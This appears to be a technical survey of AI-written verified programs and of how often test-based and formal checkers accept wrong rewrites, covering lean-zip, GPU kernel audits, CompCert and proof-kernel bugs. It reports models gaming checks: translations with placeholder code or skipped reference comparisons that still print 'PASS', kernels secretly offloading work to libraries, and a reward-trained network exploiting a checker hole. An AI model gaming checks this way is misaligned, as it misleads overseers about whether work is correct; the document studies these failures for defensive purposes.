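Agents have also written complete programs together with their proofs. The best known is lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, produced it with Claude Code in about 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem about lean-zip is that compressing any input smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) presents this theorem as a milestone.

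That theorem alone does not constrain speed or compressed size. A program that returned its input unchanged for both compression and decompression would also satisfy it. Other proofs in lean-zip cover parts of the compression format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with random and hostile inputs. In 105 million runs, a Claude agent found no memory errors in the Lean code. It did find a crash in the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs, and a serious bug in Lean's C++ runtime.

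When a program requests an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the request is for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program may write far past them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. The proofs in Ye and colleagues' study also assume that the runtime is correct.

ImperialViolet describes the nearest comparison for speed, a decoder for the newer Zstandard format that is also written in Lean. The decoder ran ten times slower than the standard zstd program. Its author calls it a toy, but the gap is similar to the one between Aqueduct's ports and their originals.

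A verified program can produce fast code without being fast itself. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) presents a compiler that Claude Code wrote in Lean for a small Fortran-like language. Rinard reports that its compiled code took 2.18 times as long on average as code from the Fortran compiler gfortran at -O2 on a standard set of numerical kernels. It ran faster than gfortran's unoptimized code on all but three kernels.

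In *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026), a person writes only a specification, not an original program. For the maximum of a list, the specification requires that the result be in the list and that no element be larger. A model must write the program, prove that it meets the specification, and prove that the specification allows exactly one result for each input. The model can therefore choose how the program computes the result, but not what the result is. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, checks the proofs.

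Two models implemented the same three specifications: a Sudoku solver, a compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both met every proof obligation, but the speeds of their programs were very different. These are the running times in seconds, before and after one round of optimization:

| Workload | Claude Fable 5.1, before | Claude Fable 5.1, after | GPT 6 Astra, before | GPT 6 Astra, after |
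|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | over 900 | 47.84 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | crashed | 25.63 |
| Interpreting a billion steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |

Fable's optimized programs were 9 to 368 times as fast as Astra's across all the workloads. Astra had spent far less time on them, and Henniger and colleagues could not tell whether it would have caught up with the same budget.

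### What the proofs cost to write

| Task | Model | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuting a loop-free LLVM rewrite | GPT-5.5 | 1 minute | $0.08 |
| Proving a loop-free LLVM rewrite | GPT-5.5 | 12 minutes | $1.47 |
| The same without Trivet's prepared cases | GPT-5.5 | 51 minutes | $13.23 |
| Proving an LLVM rewrite that removes a loop | GPT-5.5 | 25 minutes | $2.93 |
| Three Djinnlang programs | GPT 6 Astra | 33 minutes | $47 |
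| Three Djinnlang programs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 21 hours | $1,026 |
| Djinnlang's own translator | GPT 6 Astra | several days | $1,950 |

The LLVM figures are averages over the rewrites that Liao and colleagues' system proved both with and without the prepared cases. The prepared cases cut the cost of a proof by almost 90%, and much of the saving therefore came from ordinary software that left the model less to prove. Without the prepared cases, the model failed to prove 13 of the 60 correct loop-free rewrites.

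In Lopes and colleagues' study of complete programs, Alive2 timed out on 5,472 pairs of functions. At $1.47 each, proofs for all of them would cost about $8,000 if all the rewrites were correct and Trivet supported the features in them. That could be worthwhile for a release of widely used software, but probably not for every build.

Faster programs can need much longer proofs. When Claude Fable 5.1 optimized the Djinnlang interpreter, the code grew from 257 to 1,440 lines and the proofs from 655 to 2,564. The interpreter became about four times as fast, and optimizing it took most of the $666 spent on Fable's optimization round.

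This effort is small by the standards of earlier proof work. According to a post on ImperialViolet, the engineers behind the seL4 kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. The post also reports that several models can now prove demanding properties of a Zstandard decoding table in about 20 minutes, for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code wrote about 6,000 lines of Rocq proof for one compiler pass over roughly 96 hours.

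### The unmeasured cost of the proof requirement

None of these experiments measures how much faster the programs would have been without the proof requirement. Measuring this would take two runs with the same model, budget and starting code, one with the requirement and one without. Ye and colleagues list this comparison as future work. The runs need to match because, with the two Djinnlang models, changing only the model and effort altered the speed by a factor of up to 368.

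Having to write the proof seems to affect what code models write. The agent's table method for increasing subsequences takes time proportional to n² for a list of n elements, while a well-known algorithm takes about n log n steps. For 1,000 elements, the difference is roughly 500,000 steps versus 10,000. The agent may have stopped at the slower method because its proof was easier, or it may not have tried the faster one. For the Zstandard decoder, the models had to change the code that builds the decoder's table before they could prove anything about it, because the code's step-by-step style was hard to reason about.

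Rinard's comparison of proved and checked optimizations gives the clearest evidence. For an optimization that removes assignments whose values the program never uses, the agent's first proved version handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment and repeatedly swept through the entire program until nothing changed. After the supervisor intervened, the agent switched to an algorithm that revisits only the affected instructions, and the analysis became 137 times as fast on average. The new analysis still ended with one complete sweep that only the proof needed. For another optimization, the agent later proved that the corresponding sweep was unnecessary and removed it.

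The supervisor recovered much of the lost speed by asking for better algorithms and accepting more proof work. These figures measure the speed of the optimizer, not of the programs it compiles.

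## Audits of what checkers wrongly accept

Writing a proof takes time and may lead a model to choose slower code. Whether a proof is worth requiring depends on how many wrong rewrites a weaker check would accept. Several groups have measured this by re-examining programs that a checker had accepted, using a stricter method. Most of these programs are GPU kernels (unrelated to proof kernels), which run on graphics processors and do the heavy arithmetic in neural networks. Language models now write many of them, and the usual check is a test.

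### Kernels that had already passed a test

The 39.5% that Ye and colleagues cite comes from an audit in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026). The audited kernels came from a public collection, and each replaces one module of PyTorch, a neural network library. The standard test in this field runs a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size. It typically accepts the kernel if every output differs from the original's by at most 0.01 plus 1%.

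The audit covered 2,638 kernels with a speedup recorded in the collection, which indicated that they had passed the system's own test. Shah and Shrestha ran each kernel on inputs of other sizes, on extreme values and at lower precision. They also ran it five times on the same input to see whether the results matched exactly. Some of their checks allow for rounding, with a tolerance based on how rounding errors add up. For a sum of 10,000 32-bit numbers of size about 1, the tolerance is roughly 0.00005, about 200 times smaller than 0.01.

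Of the kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% failed in a way that did not depend on any tolerance, so rounding cannot explain those failures. The audit rejected 1,487 kernels that the standard test accepted, and accepted only 14 that the standard test rejected. It also rejected all 19 kernels that Shah and Shrestha had broken on purpose, and passed a kernel of their own whose results they had confirmed separately in 64-bit arithmetic.

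One check accounts for most of the 39.5%. It puts infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as 0/0) into the input and requires the output to contain them exactly where the original's output does. Suppose the original replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves NaN unchanged. A kernel that returns x if x > 0 and 0 otherwise turns NaN into 0, because x > 0 is false when x is NaN. A NaN during training can be a sign that something has gone wrong, and this kernel would remove that sign.

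Without that check, the 39.5% falls to 8.7% and the 62.1% to 42.9%. Shah and Shrestha concede that a kernel's author may never have meant it to handle such inputs, but they argue that a drop-in replacement has to match the original. The figure that matters to a user depends on the specification. Most of the failures behind the 39.5% do no harm if the surrounding program guarantees finite inputs, but otherwise these kernels are wrong rewrites.

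### Six validators under one audit

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined six test-based checkers, which it calls validators, on 716 kernels from seven collections. It checked whether each kernel's output is right, whether the kernel does the main computation itself instead of calling a ready-made library routine, and whether the measured time covers all its work.

To judge the output, the audit runs the original in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The difference between the two results shows how much rounding error is normal, and the audit allows roughly four times that much.

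To detect library use, the audit records which routines a kernel calls and then tests whether the output depends on the suspicious ones. For example, if a kernel calls a library's matrix multiplication, the audit reruns the kernel and replaces the result of that call with random numbers of a similar size. If the final output changes by more than 0.1%, it depended on the library call.

The audit checks for timing violations by looking for tampering with the functions that read the clock. It found no violations in the 716 kernels. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the audit also missed a kernel that Li and colleagues had built to keep work out of the measured time by a different method.

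Of the 716 kernels, 172 passed the audit, 397 failed and 147 got no verdict. Among the kernels that a validator had accepted and that got an audit verdict, 51.7% to 66.9% failed, depending on the validator.

Most of these failures involve kernels that still produce correct output. On the two largest collections, the audit found wrong output in 4.0% to 10.1% of the accepted kernels and forbidden library use in 51.9% to 67.5%. A kernel that passes its work to a library computes the right result but breaks the rule that the kernel must be new code, which matters to anyone who rewards a model for writing kernels.

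People also disagree about the rule on library use. The prompts behind the two largest collections had no general ban on using libraries. In one handwritten kernel, library routines took up 99.6% of the GPU's time. All six validators accepted the kernel and the audit rejected it, but two human reviewers called it clean because it was openly described as leaving the matrix multiplications unchanged.

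These reviewers examined 120 of the kernels without seeing any verdicts. Where the audit reached a verdict, it failed about 96% of the kernels the reviewers considered defective, but passed only about 63% of those they considered clean. The reviewers' labels imply that 44% to 52% of the accepted kernels in the two largest collections were bad, compared with 56% to 71% according to the audit. Part of the gap comes from the library rule and part from mistakes by the reviewers or the audit, but the study can't determine how much each contributes.

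### Rates that depend on the sample

The sample includes 60 constructed controls, which is one reason the figures of 51.7% and 66.9% are not general error rates. These controls are kernels written to call a vendor's library so that Li and colleagues could test whether the audit would detect the calls. The audit rejected 56 of the 60 kernels. MusaCoder, a validator that scans for certain library calls, accepted only one of those 56, while the other five validators each accepted between 39 and 56.

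The controls change which validator looks best. Without them or a small handwritten set, 49.7% of the kernels that the CUDA-Agent validator accepted failed the audit, compared with 52.4% for MusaCoder. With the 60 controls added, CUDA-Agent's share rises to 56.9%, while MusaCoder's stays almost the same at 52.2%. These percentages depend on the number of controls as well as on the validators.

Even without controls, the share of accepted rewrites that are wrong depends on the proposer as well as the checker. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct rewrites and 10% of wrong ones. If 10 of 100 proposed rewrites are wrong, it accepts 81 correct ones and 1 wrong one, so about 1% of what it accepts is wrong. If 90 of the 100 are wrong, it accepts 9 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, so 50% of what it accepts is wrong.

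This effect is large in Li and colleagues' data. In the collection from a system called CUDA-L1, 148 of the 150 decided kernels failed the audit, so almost any kernel that a validator accepted from it would count as a failure. In another collection, only 21 of 57 failed.

How often accepted answers are wrong also depends on the task. *Can You Check That?* (2026) describes a system for managing computer networks in which small language models produce answers and simple checks filter them. The share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 5.6% on one task to 30.0% on another, because some tasks allow much stronger checks than others.

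### What a stricter rule costs

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of using a stricter rule to choose which kernels people get. They used 232 tasks with five candidate kernels each. For each existing validator, they checked a task's candidates in a fixed order and delivered the first one accepted. Under the audit's rule, they delivered the fastest accepted candidate if any had a reliable timing, and otherwise the first accepted one. If no candidate was accepted, they delivered nothing for that task. Human reviewers then judged the delivered kernels, counting both wrong results and undeclared library use as unsafe.

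| Rule for accepting a kernel | Tasks covered | Unsafe deliveries | Share of deliveries that were unsafe | Other deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 93 (40.1%) | 14 | 15.1% | 79 |
| MusaCoder | 167 (72.0%) | 50 | 29.9% | 117 |
| DeepReinforce | 171 (73.7%) | 52 | 30.4% | 119 |
| robust-kbench | 173 (74.6%) | 70 | 40.5% | 103 |
| KernelBench | 183 (78.9%) | 64 | 35.0% | 119 |
| KernelGYM | 210 (90.5%) | 73 | 34.8% | 137 |
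| The audit | 62 (26.7%) | 1 or 2 | 1.6% to 3.2% | 60 or 61 |

The audit's count is uncertain because one of its deliveries was never reviewed by a human. Selecting for speed probably explains little of the difference in safety. By the audit's own labels, choosing the fastest candidate instead of the first changed the share of tasks with an unsafe delivery by less than one percentage point on average, while the stricter check changed it by about 31 points. Using the stricter check instead of KernelGYM's avoids 71 or 72 unsafe kernels but loses 76 or 77 others. Using it instead of CUDA-Agent's avoids 12 or 13 and loses 18 or 19. Because a wrong kernel does more harm than a missed speedup, the stricter check is the better choice for most uses, even though it leaves nearly three quarters of the tasks without a delivered kernel.

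A looser rule does not always lead to a higher share of unsafe deliveries, though. KernelGYM covered more tasks than robust-kbench, yet its share was lower. Some of the errors therefore come from what a validator checks, not just from how strict it is.

Most of the audit's lost coverage comes from missing verdicts. Of the 1,160 candidates, it accepted 184, failed 187, and could not decide the other 789. For most of these candidates, Li and colleagues relied on older audit runs with less complete evidence, so a full rerun might cover more tasks. Timestamps from one part of the experiment suggest that the audit also took about six times as long as the existing validators, although the two sets of timings did not cover the same kernels.

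The experiment doesn't show how much speed the strict rule loses, because timings on the shared machine were so unstable that only 15 of the 62 delivered kernels had usable timings. Only six of the 232 tasks had an accepted kernel with a reliably measured speedup.

### Language models as judges

Some systems ask a language model to judge what their other checks cannot decide. According to Ye and colleagues, one such system, T-LLM, has a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%. It combines a model as judge with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs up to a bounded number of steps. Both can accept wrong programs, because CBMC misses errors that appear only after the bound and the model can approve a wrong program that looks plausible.

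Models differ greatly as judges. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) planted errors in mathematical models of the kind that companies use for planning, and compared ways of finding them. These are not programs, but the pattern probably carries over:

| Method | Planted errors found | Correct models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A set of tests designed to raise no false alarms | 47.7% | 0.0% |
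| Qwen as judge | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| A small version of DeepSeek R1 as judge | 43.2% | 1.7% |

The tests missed more than half of the errors, but every error they reported was real. Qwen found most errors largely because it rejected so much. The study's best arrangement runs the tests first and then has a model review whatever the tests did not reject. Together they found 98.1% of the detectable errors. All the false alarms came from the model, whose rejections a person can recheck.

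A model can also audit programs after a checker has accepted them. Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, had language models translate scientific programs between three frameworks for parallel computing. Their system accepted a translation if it ran to the end and printed no failure message. Of 999 translations, 700 passed, and a model then rejected 117 of these, or one in six. In 31 cases, the program contained placeholder code instead of the real computation. In another 25, the program skipped its own comparison with a reference, and at least one of these programs still printed "PASS".

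The reviewing model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had also written a third of the translations, so the count of 117 is only an estimate. The placeholder cases are still easy to explain, because the repair loop ran until the failure message disappeared, and a program that computes nothing has few ways to fail.

### Limits and bugs in Alive2

A formal checker covers every input within its limits, so its false acceptances come from those limits or from bugs. Fang and colleagues report wrong verdicts from Alive2 on loops, which it checks only up to a bound. Xu and colleagues found a bug in Alive2 while searching for missed optimizations.

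In a test by Lopes and colleagues, Alive2 would have missed seven of 36 known LLVM bugs. This is the closest result to an error rate, but the sample contained only bugs, so it can't show what share of Alive2's acceptances are wrong. That share should be much lower when Alive2 checks a mature compiler, which rarely makes mistakes, than when it checks a language model's output.

### What CompCert's proof leaves to trust

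CompCert's proof covers most of the compiler, but not its first and last stages. Largely unproved code turns the source text into the representation where the proof begins. The proved part then produces a list of abstract instructions. Unproved code expands some of them and prints them all as text, and an ordinary assembler and linker, usually from GCC or LLVM, build the finished program.

Csmith generates random C programs, which testers compile with different compilers to see whether the results agree. The bugs that its developers reported in CompCert in 2011 were in the specification and the unproved parts, according to Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. In one case, CompCert emitted an address offset too large for the PowerPC instruction that used it. The assembler rejected the instruction, so compilation failed instead of producing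 a wrong program.

Monniaux and Boulmé went through everything that CompCert and two of its variants trust, along with the bugs that people had found over the years. None of the bugs was in the proved parts. The unproved parts had several:

- **Reading the source.** One test function declared an array t of four bytes and, on the same line, an array s of the same size as t. CompCert gave s only three bytes, because it looked up an older array t outside the function.
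- **Printing instructions.** The Verimag version of CompCert printed the instruction "nand" as "and". For every input bit, the two give opposite results. The bug survived because the compiler rarely chooses this instruction, and random programs eventually exposed it.
- **Expanding instructions.** CompCert replaces a request to copy a block of memory with a sequence of real instructions. On four families of processors, a faulty test of whether two registers were the same led to wrong programs, with no warning at any stage.

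Other errors were in the specification of the processor. The Kalray processor's special read instruction, which sped up the array loop in the Verimag slides, returns 0 instead of crashing when the address is invalid. The specification also gave 0 for invalid addresses, but it used C's definition of invalid, which includes the address just past the end of an array. The processor rejects an address only if the whole memory page around it is off limits, so it will usually return whatever is stored there. An optimization that relied on the 0 could have had a complete proof and still produced wrong code. The fix was to specify the result as undefined, which permits any value.

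In a similar error, the specification for three families of processors did not list every register that expanded instructions overwrite for temporary storage. No program went wrong, because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. But somebody could have added a standard optimization that used them for important values, proved it correct, and obtained a compiler that produced wrong code. The poison bugs that Kang and colleagues found in LLVM were also dormant, and a proof does not remove this risk when the specification is wrong.

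CompCert's theorem also assumes that arithmetic rounds to the nearest number, but a program can switch the processor to another rounding mode. For example, if a machine keeps three digits and the program sets it to round down, 2/3 should be 0.666. A compiler that computes the division in advance, assuming the usual mode, stores 0.667 instead. The theorem also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. In theory, an optimization proved correct could delete the code that handles a failed request, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

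Despite these gaps, they report that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. The remaining bugs are mostly routine mistakes, such as operands in the wrong order or a forgotten case. They observe that researchers have given more attention to exotic risks in the proof assistant than to these mistakes, even though the mistakes caused the actual failures.

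### Bugs in proof kernels

CompCert's proof depends on Coq's kernel, which can also have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that people have found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. Several involved the rules that prevent circular definitions. Others were in two fast evaluators that Coq's developers added because the kernel computes slowly. One of these bugs allowed users to prove a false statement using a type with more than 255 alternatives. Every statement follows from a false one, so a single bug of this kind is enough to "prove" any rewrite correct.

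Coq's developers fix such bugs and keep a public list of them, noting whether someone could trigger each one by accident. A separate program, coqchk, can recheck finished proofs and report whether their author turned off any safety checks. Researchers have also used Coq to prove that a large part of its kernel is correct.

Monniaux and Boulmé consider it very unlikely that a kernel bug has led to a wrong optimization in CompCert, because its developers would have had to trigger the bug by mistake and then miss the error in both the source code and testing. This is a good argument for human developers who want a correct compiler, but a weaker one for a proposer that searches for anything the checker will accept. Shypula and colleagues' network found a hole in two checkers by trial and reward, without any intention to cheat, and then used it on other functions. A model rewarded for every accepted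 proof could likewise find a kernel bug too obscure for developers to trigger by mistake.

### Remedies and their price

The wrong acceptances above have five kinds of cause, and a remedy for one does little for the others:

| Cause | Example | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check is too weak | Tests without NaN, loops checked up to a bound | Add checks or require a proof | More correct rewrites that get no verdict |
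| The checker has a bug | Alive2, Coq's fast evaluators | Prove the checker correct or add a second one | Months of proof work, or extra time for every check |
| The specification is wrong | The special read instruction | Test the specification on the real processor | Thorough tests for each type of processor |
| The property is outside the specification | Timing leaks, rounding modes | Add the property to the specification | New theory, and fewer permitted rewrites |
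| A step after the check goes wrong | "Nand" printed as "and" | Test that step, or check the finished machine code | More testing, or a harder comparison |

Tightening a weak test has limited benefits. Shah and Shrestha describe an earlier experiment in which fitting the tolerance to each operation raised the share of planted errors caught from 73.2% to 82.4%. However, the test then rejected 20 of 1,882 correct kernels, where it had previously rejected none. Tightening the tolerance also cannot reveal a missing NaN if the test never tries one.

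For loops, the easiest remedy is to treat "no error found up to the bound" as inconclusive and keep the original code. This also rejects every correct rewrite that the checker cannot follow to the end of the loop. A proof can recover some of these rewrites, as Liao and colleagues' system does for simple loops, but it takes minutes instead of seconds.

A second checker helps against bugs only if it doesn't share them. If two tools both rely on Z3, they will both repeat its wrong answers. Independent proof kernels are easier to build, because a kernel is small enough for someone else to write another one. Ye and colleagues' rules for Lean also exclude the fast evaluators, which removes a common source of kernel bugs but makes proofs that need heavy computation slower or impractical.

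Processor specifications can be tested like other software. For ARM processors, researchers have written a formal description of the instructions and run it against ARM's own validation tests. Monniaux and Boulmé would prioritize this kind of work, but they note that CompCert can't adopt the ARM description directly. CompCert treats a pointer as a memory block plus a position inside it, while the ARM description uses plain bits, and someone would have to prove that the two representations are consistent.

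Adding a property to the specification usually shrinks the set of rewrites that a checker can accept. CryptOpt's checker blocks two common timing leaks by rejecting every jump, which is acceptable for cryptographic arithmetic but would rule out nearly all other code. A compiler that allowed for every rounding mode could no longer compute most fractional results at compile time. Ye and colleagues note that requiring exact equality can also be stricter than callers need when a small numerical error would do no harm.

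For the steps after the check, Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematically testing every instruction that CompCert can print. They also recommend moving the choice between different expansions into the proved part, so that the unproved code only has to print a fixed sequence. AbsInt sells a tool, Valex, that compares the final binary with CompCert's output for certain processors.

The developers of the seL4 operating system kernel went further by compiling with GCC instead of CompCert and checking the resulting machine code. They therefore have to trust the solvers used in the check, but not the compiler. Gernot Heiser, who leads the project, argued that CompCert would leave a gap in their proof because nobody could be sure that CompCert's assumptions about C matched theirs.

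## Where such checkers are in use and which domains lack them

seL4's developers check the machine code of an entire kernel, but few projects check that much. Most checkers in everyday use compare something smaller, such as one compiler rule or one circuit module.

### Compiler rules and cryptography

LLVM's developers mainly use Alive2 before an optimization enters the compiler. Since June 2020, a public website has let anyone enter two versions of a function and have Alive2 check whether the second can correctly replace the first. By early 2025, more than 800 issues in LLVM's tracker linked to this site, and the project's guidelines strongly suggested checking new rewrites in InstCombine. By then, Alive2 had exposed 97 bugs in LLVM's optimization passes, and an experimental extension had exposed 40 more in the part of LLVM that emits 64-bit ARM code.

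The site ran on a two-core cloud machine and stopped each check after ten seconds. This can be enough because developers check one short rule at a time. If the check fails, the developer can narrow the rule or drop it, and LLVM works as before.

Web browsers also run code with correctness proofs. Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL, which Chrome uses for secure connections, includes routines from Fiat Cryptography, the generator whose output CryptOpt takes as its starting point. The proofs establish that each routine's result equals a given formula modulo a large prime, which for Curve25519 is 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Fiat Cryptography has no untrusted proposer, because its developers proved its transformations correct in Coq beforehand.

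### Circuits that language models rewrite

Chip designers had good reason to adopt equivalence checking early, since a manufactured chip is hard to repair. They describe a circuit at register-transfer level (RTL), as a set of registers and rules for computing each register's next value at each clock tick. A synthesis tool turns this description into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. Equivalence is decidable because a circuit has finite memory. But 300 one-bit registers have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so checking tools have to reason about many states at once.

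*AUTOGATE* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial equivalence checker on circuits that Claude Opus 4.7 had rewritten. The rewrites were meant to save power through clock gating, which switches off the clock signal to registers whose values are not about to change. A synthesis tool adds clock gating only where the code contains a condition it can use to stop the clock. The model can add such a condition by, for example, replacing "store d in q at every tick" with "store d in q if q differs from d". The two are equivalent because storing d changes nothing when q already equals d.

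Finding good opportunities to save power requires a record of which registers change over millions of clock cycles, which is far more data than a language model can read. A separate program therefore groups registers that tend to stay unchanged at the same time and gives the model a short report. Each rewrite must pass simulation, a formal equivalence check and a timing check. The original module stays unless a rewrite passes all three and saves power within the area limits.

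The savings below are for dynamic power, the part that comes from switching. The synthesis tool's own clock gating was at its most aggressive setting, so the comparison is like one against code compiled with -O3.

| Design | Average cut in dynamic power | Average change in area |
|---|---|---|
| Six small circuits | 49.31% | +0.15% |
| NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator | 19.34% | −3.46% |
| BlackParrot, an open-source processor | 7.96% | +0.04% |
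| Production design A | 6.86% | +0.42% |
| Production design B | 0.45% | +0.02% |

The savings were much smaller on large designs, and smallest on one that engineers had already optimized heavily. On BlackParrot, the 7.96% saving amounts to only about 3.6% of total power. Individual small circuits also differed widely from the averages in area, ranging from a 35% reduction for a multiplier to a 23% increase for a divider.

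The equivalence check does not cover power, and some correct rewrites increased it. When the system optimized design A for a single workload, power fell on nine of 13 workloads and rose on the other four, by as much as 10.73%. Adding a second, different workload to the optimization raised the number of improved workloads to 12. Souper's slower version of Clang was a similar case, in which the checker worked correctly but did not cover speed.

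Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, minimized the product of a circuit's area, power and delay. Cutting each by 10% would lower the product by about 27%. On three test circuits, the product fell by 22% to 28% with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 18% to 34% with GPT-5.5. Each candidate had to match the original on 10,000 random inputs and then pass a formal check covering every sequence of inputs. The formal check compared only the RTL versions, and Cuyckens and colleagues relied on tests for the netlist, so they had to trust the synthesis tool for anything the tests missed.

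### Queries, quantum circuits, tensors and packet filters

A database can often answer a query faster by running a different but equivalent query. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same rows, each the same number of times, on every database that obeys its declared rules. Suppose a query asks for customers' email addresses without duplicates, and no two customers may share an address. The database can skip removing duplicates only if every customer must also have an address, because many databases allow several customers to have none, and the original query merges these blanks into one row. WeTune, a system from 2022, enumerates small query plans and uses a solver to find which pairs are equivalent and under which conditions.

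Two quantum circuits are equivalent if they perform the same operation on every input state, apart from a common phase factor that no measurement can detect. The matrix that describes this operation has about a billion rows and columns for 30 quantum bits, so comparing matrices directly soon becomes impractical. VOQC, an optimizer from 2021, applies only transformations that its developers proved correct in Coq. It can delete two consecutive NOT gates on the same quantum bit, for example, because the second undoes the first.

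Most of a neural network's running time goes to operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. TASO, from 2019, searches for rules for rewriting these operations, such as replacing A × B + A × C with A × (B + C), which saves a multiplication. A solver then proves each rule from a handwritten list of the operations' basic properties. If a listed property is wrong, the solver can prove a wrong rule.

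Mirage, a later system, also rewrites the GPU code that carries out the operations. It checks its rewrites by random testing, but with a provable error rate. The tests use whole numbers modulo a prime p instead of real numbers, so a computer can calculate exactly. If two polynomials of degree d differ modulo p, they agree on at most a fraction d/p of all inputs. For example, with d = 10 and p = 10,007, a wrong rewrite has at most a 0.1% chance of passing one random test and at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing three independent tests.

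Unlike an ordinary program, a polynomial cannot be wrong on only a handful of inputs and right everywhere else. The proposer also cannot tailor a rewrite to the test, as long as the checker draws its random numbers after seeing the rewrite. But the result applies to formulas in exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding or the missing NaNs that audits found in GPU kernels.

Linux allows small programs to filter network packets inside its kernel. The kernel's built-in verifier rejects any filter that it cannot show to be safe, such as one that might read outside its memory. K2, a 2021 optimizer, makes random edits to a filter, as STOKE does with assembly. K2 uses a solver to check that each rewrite behaves like the original on every possible packet, and the rewrite must also pass the kernel's safety check. A safe, equivalent rewrite can still be rejected if the kernel's verifier cannot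 show that it is safe.

| Domain | What the checker compares | Relation | Checker | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler rules | Two LLVM functions | Refinement | Alive2 | 97 bugs exposed in LLVM's passes |
| Elliptic curves | C code and a formula | Equality modulo a prime | Proofs in Coq | Competitive speed for 80 primes |
| Circuits | Two RTL versions | Same outputs for every sequence of inputs | Commercial tools | 0.45% to 49.31% less dynamic power |
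| Database queries | Two query plans | Same rows, equally often | Solver in WeTune | 247 queries improved that existing databases could not optimize |
| Quantum circuits | Two circuits | Same operation up to phase | Proofs in Coq | About 18% fewer gates on average |
| Tensor graphs | Two groups of operations | Equal formulas | Solver in TASO | Up to 2.8 times as fast |
| Tensor programs | Two GPU programs | Equal formulas modulo primes | Random tests in Mirage | More than 3 times as fast at best |
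| Packet filters | Two filters | Same result for every packet | Solver in K2, kernel's verifier | 6% to 26% smaller code |

The tensor figures are best cases, so they say little about typical gains.

### What the workable domains share

These domains differ in almost everything except five conditions:

- An original exists, and its behaviour defines what the replacement must do. Fiat Cryptography uses a formula instead, but the formula is short and mathematicians agreed on it long ago.
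- The language has an exact meaning, down to details such as blank entries in a database.
- The relation captures the behaviour that users depend on. Where it leaves something out, such as power, someone has to measure it separately.
- Checking costs less than the rewrite is worth.
- Keeping the original does no harm. A packet filter that stays slow still filters packets.

None of these conditions concerns the proposer. A stronger model can find better rewrites and longer proofs, which makes checking more practical, but it cannot determine on its own what users want to preserve.

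### Where equality stops working

An optimized floating-point program can be compared with the original, whose results are precisely defined, but exact equality is often stricter than users need. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. Rewriting the expression to subtract first gives 1, the correct answer, but a checker that requires identical results would reject the change. Exact proofs about floating-point circuits are possible, though one for double-precision division took 7.5 hours to run.

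Ye and colleagues suggest replacing equality with a bound on the relative error where callers can tolerate some error. The bound should be based on what the callers observe, because a loose bound would allow rewrites that lose accuracy the callers rely on.

Proving such a bound for every input can be difficult. When Cuyckens and colleagues optimized a unit that multiplies and adds numbers in compact formats, they dropped the equivalence check and instead required an error of at most 0.1% relative to a 64-bit reference on 100,000 random blocks of numbers per format. The product of area, power and delay fell by 72% on average, which closed 91% of the gap between a draft by Claude and a design that people had optimized by hand. The gain was far larger than on the formally checked circuits, but the draft also had more room for improvement, so the experiment doesn't show how much the looser check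 contributed.

In concurrent code, other threads can observe a thread's intermediate states. If a thread writes a message and then sets a flag to announce it, swapping the two writes leaves the thread's own final state unchanged, but another thread may see the flag and read an old message. Ye and colleagues therefore call for a relation over the sequences of events that callers can observe. The number of sequences grows quickly. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

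Input and output are outside Lean's logic, but developers can model them. Ye and colleagues propose modeling a program as a function that takes the responses received so far and returns the next request or the final result. If the original program reads a settings file twice and the rewrite reads it once, the two issue different requests, so strict equality rejects the rewrite. Their results may also differ if the file can change between the two reads. Someone has to decide whether that difference matters before a checker can be useful here.

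Whole applications combine these difficulties, but checking equivalence at the boundary of a module can limit them. If a module keeps its data format private, only the functions it offers to the rest of the program have to stay equivalent, and everything inside may change. Ye and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the slowdown from moving applications to Lean. A tool called Aeneas translates part of the Rust language into Lean functions. An agent could optimize the Rust code and prove that the Lean translations of the original and optimized versions are equal. Users would run the Rust code at native speed, but they would have to trust the translation.

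A trained neural network is an exact function, so the original network could serve as the specification for an optimized version. Rounding the weights to make the network smaller, however, is expected to change its outputs slightly, and the new outputs only need to be equally good. Nobody has an exact definition of "equally good" for a language model, so the check relies on benchmarks, which have all the weaknesses of tests. TASO avoids this problem because it regroups the network's operations without changing its weights.

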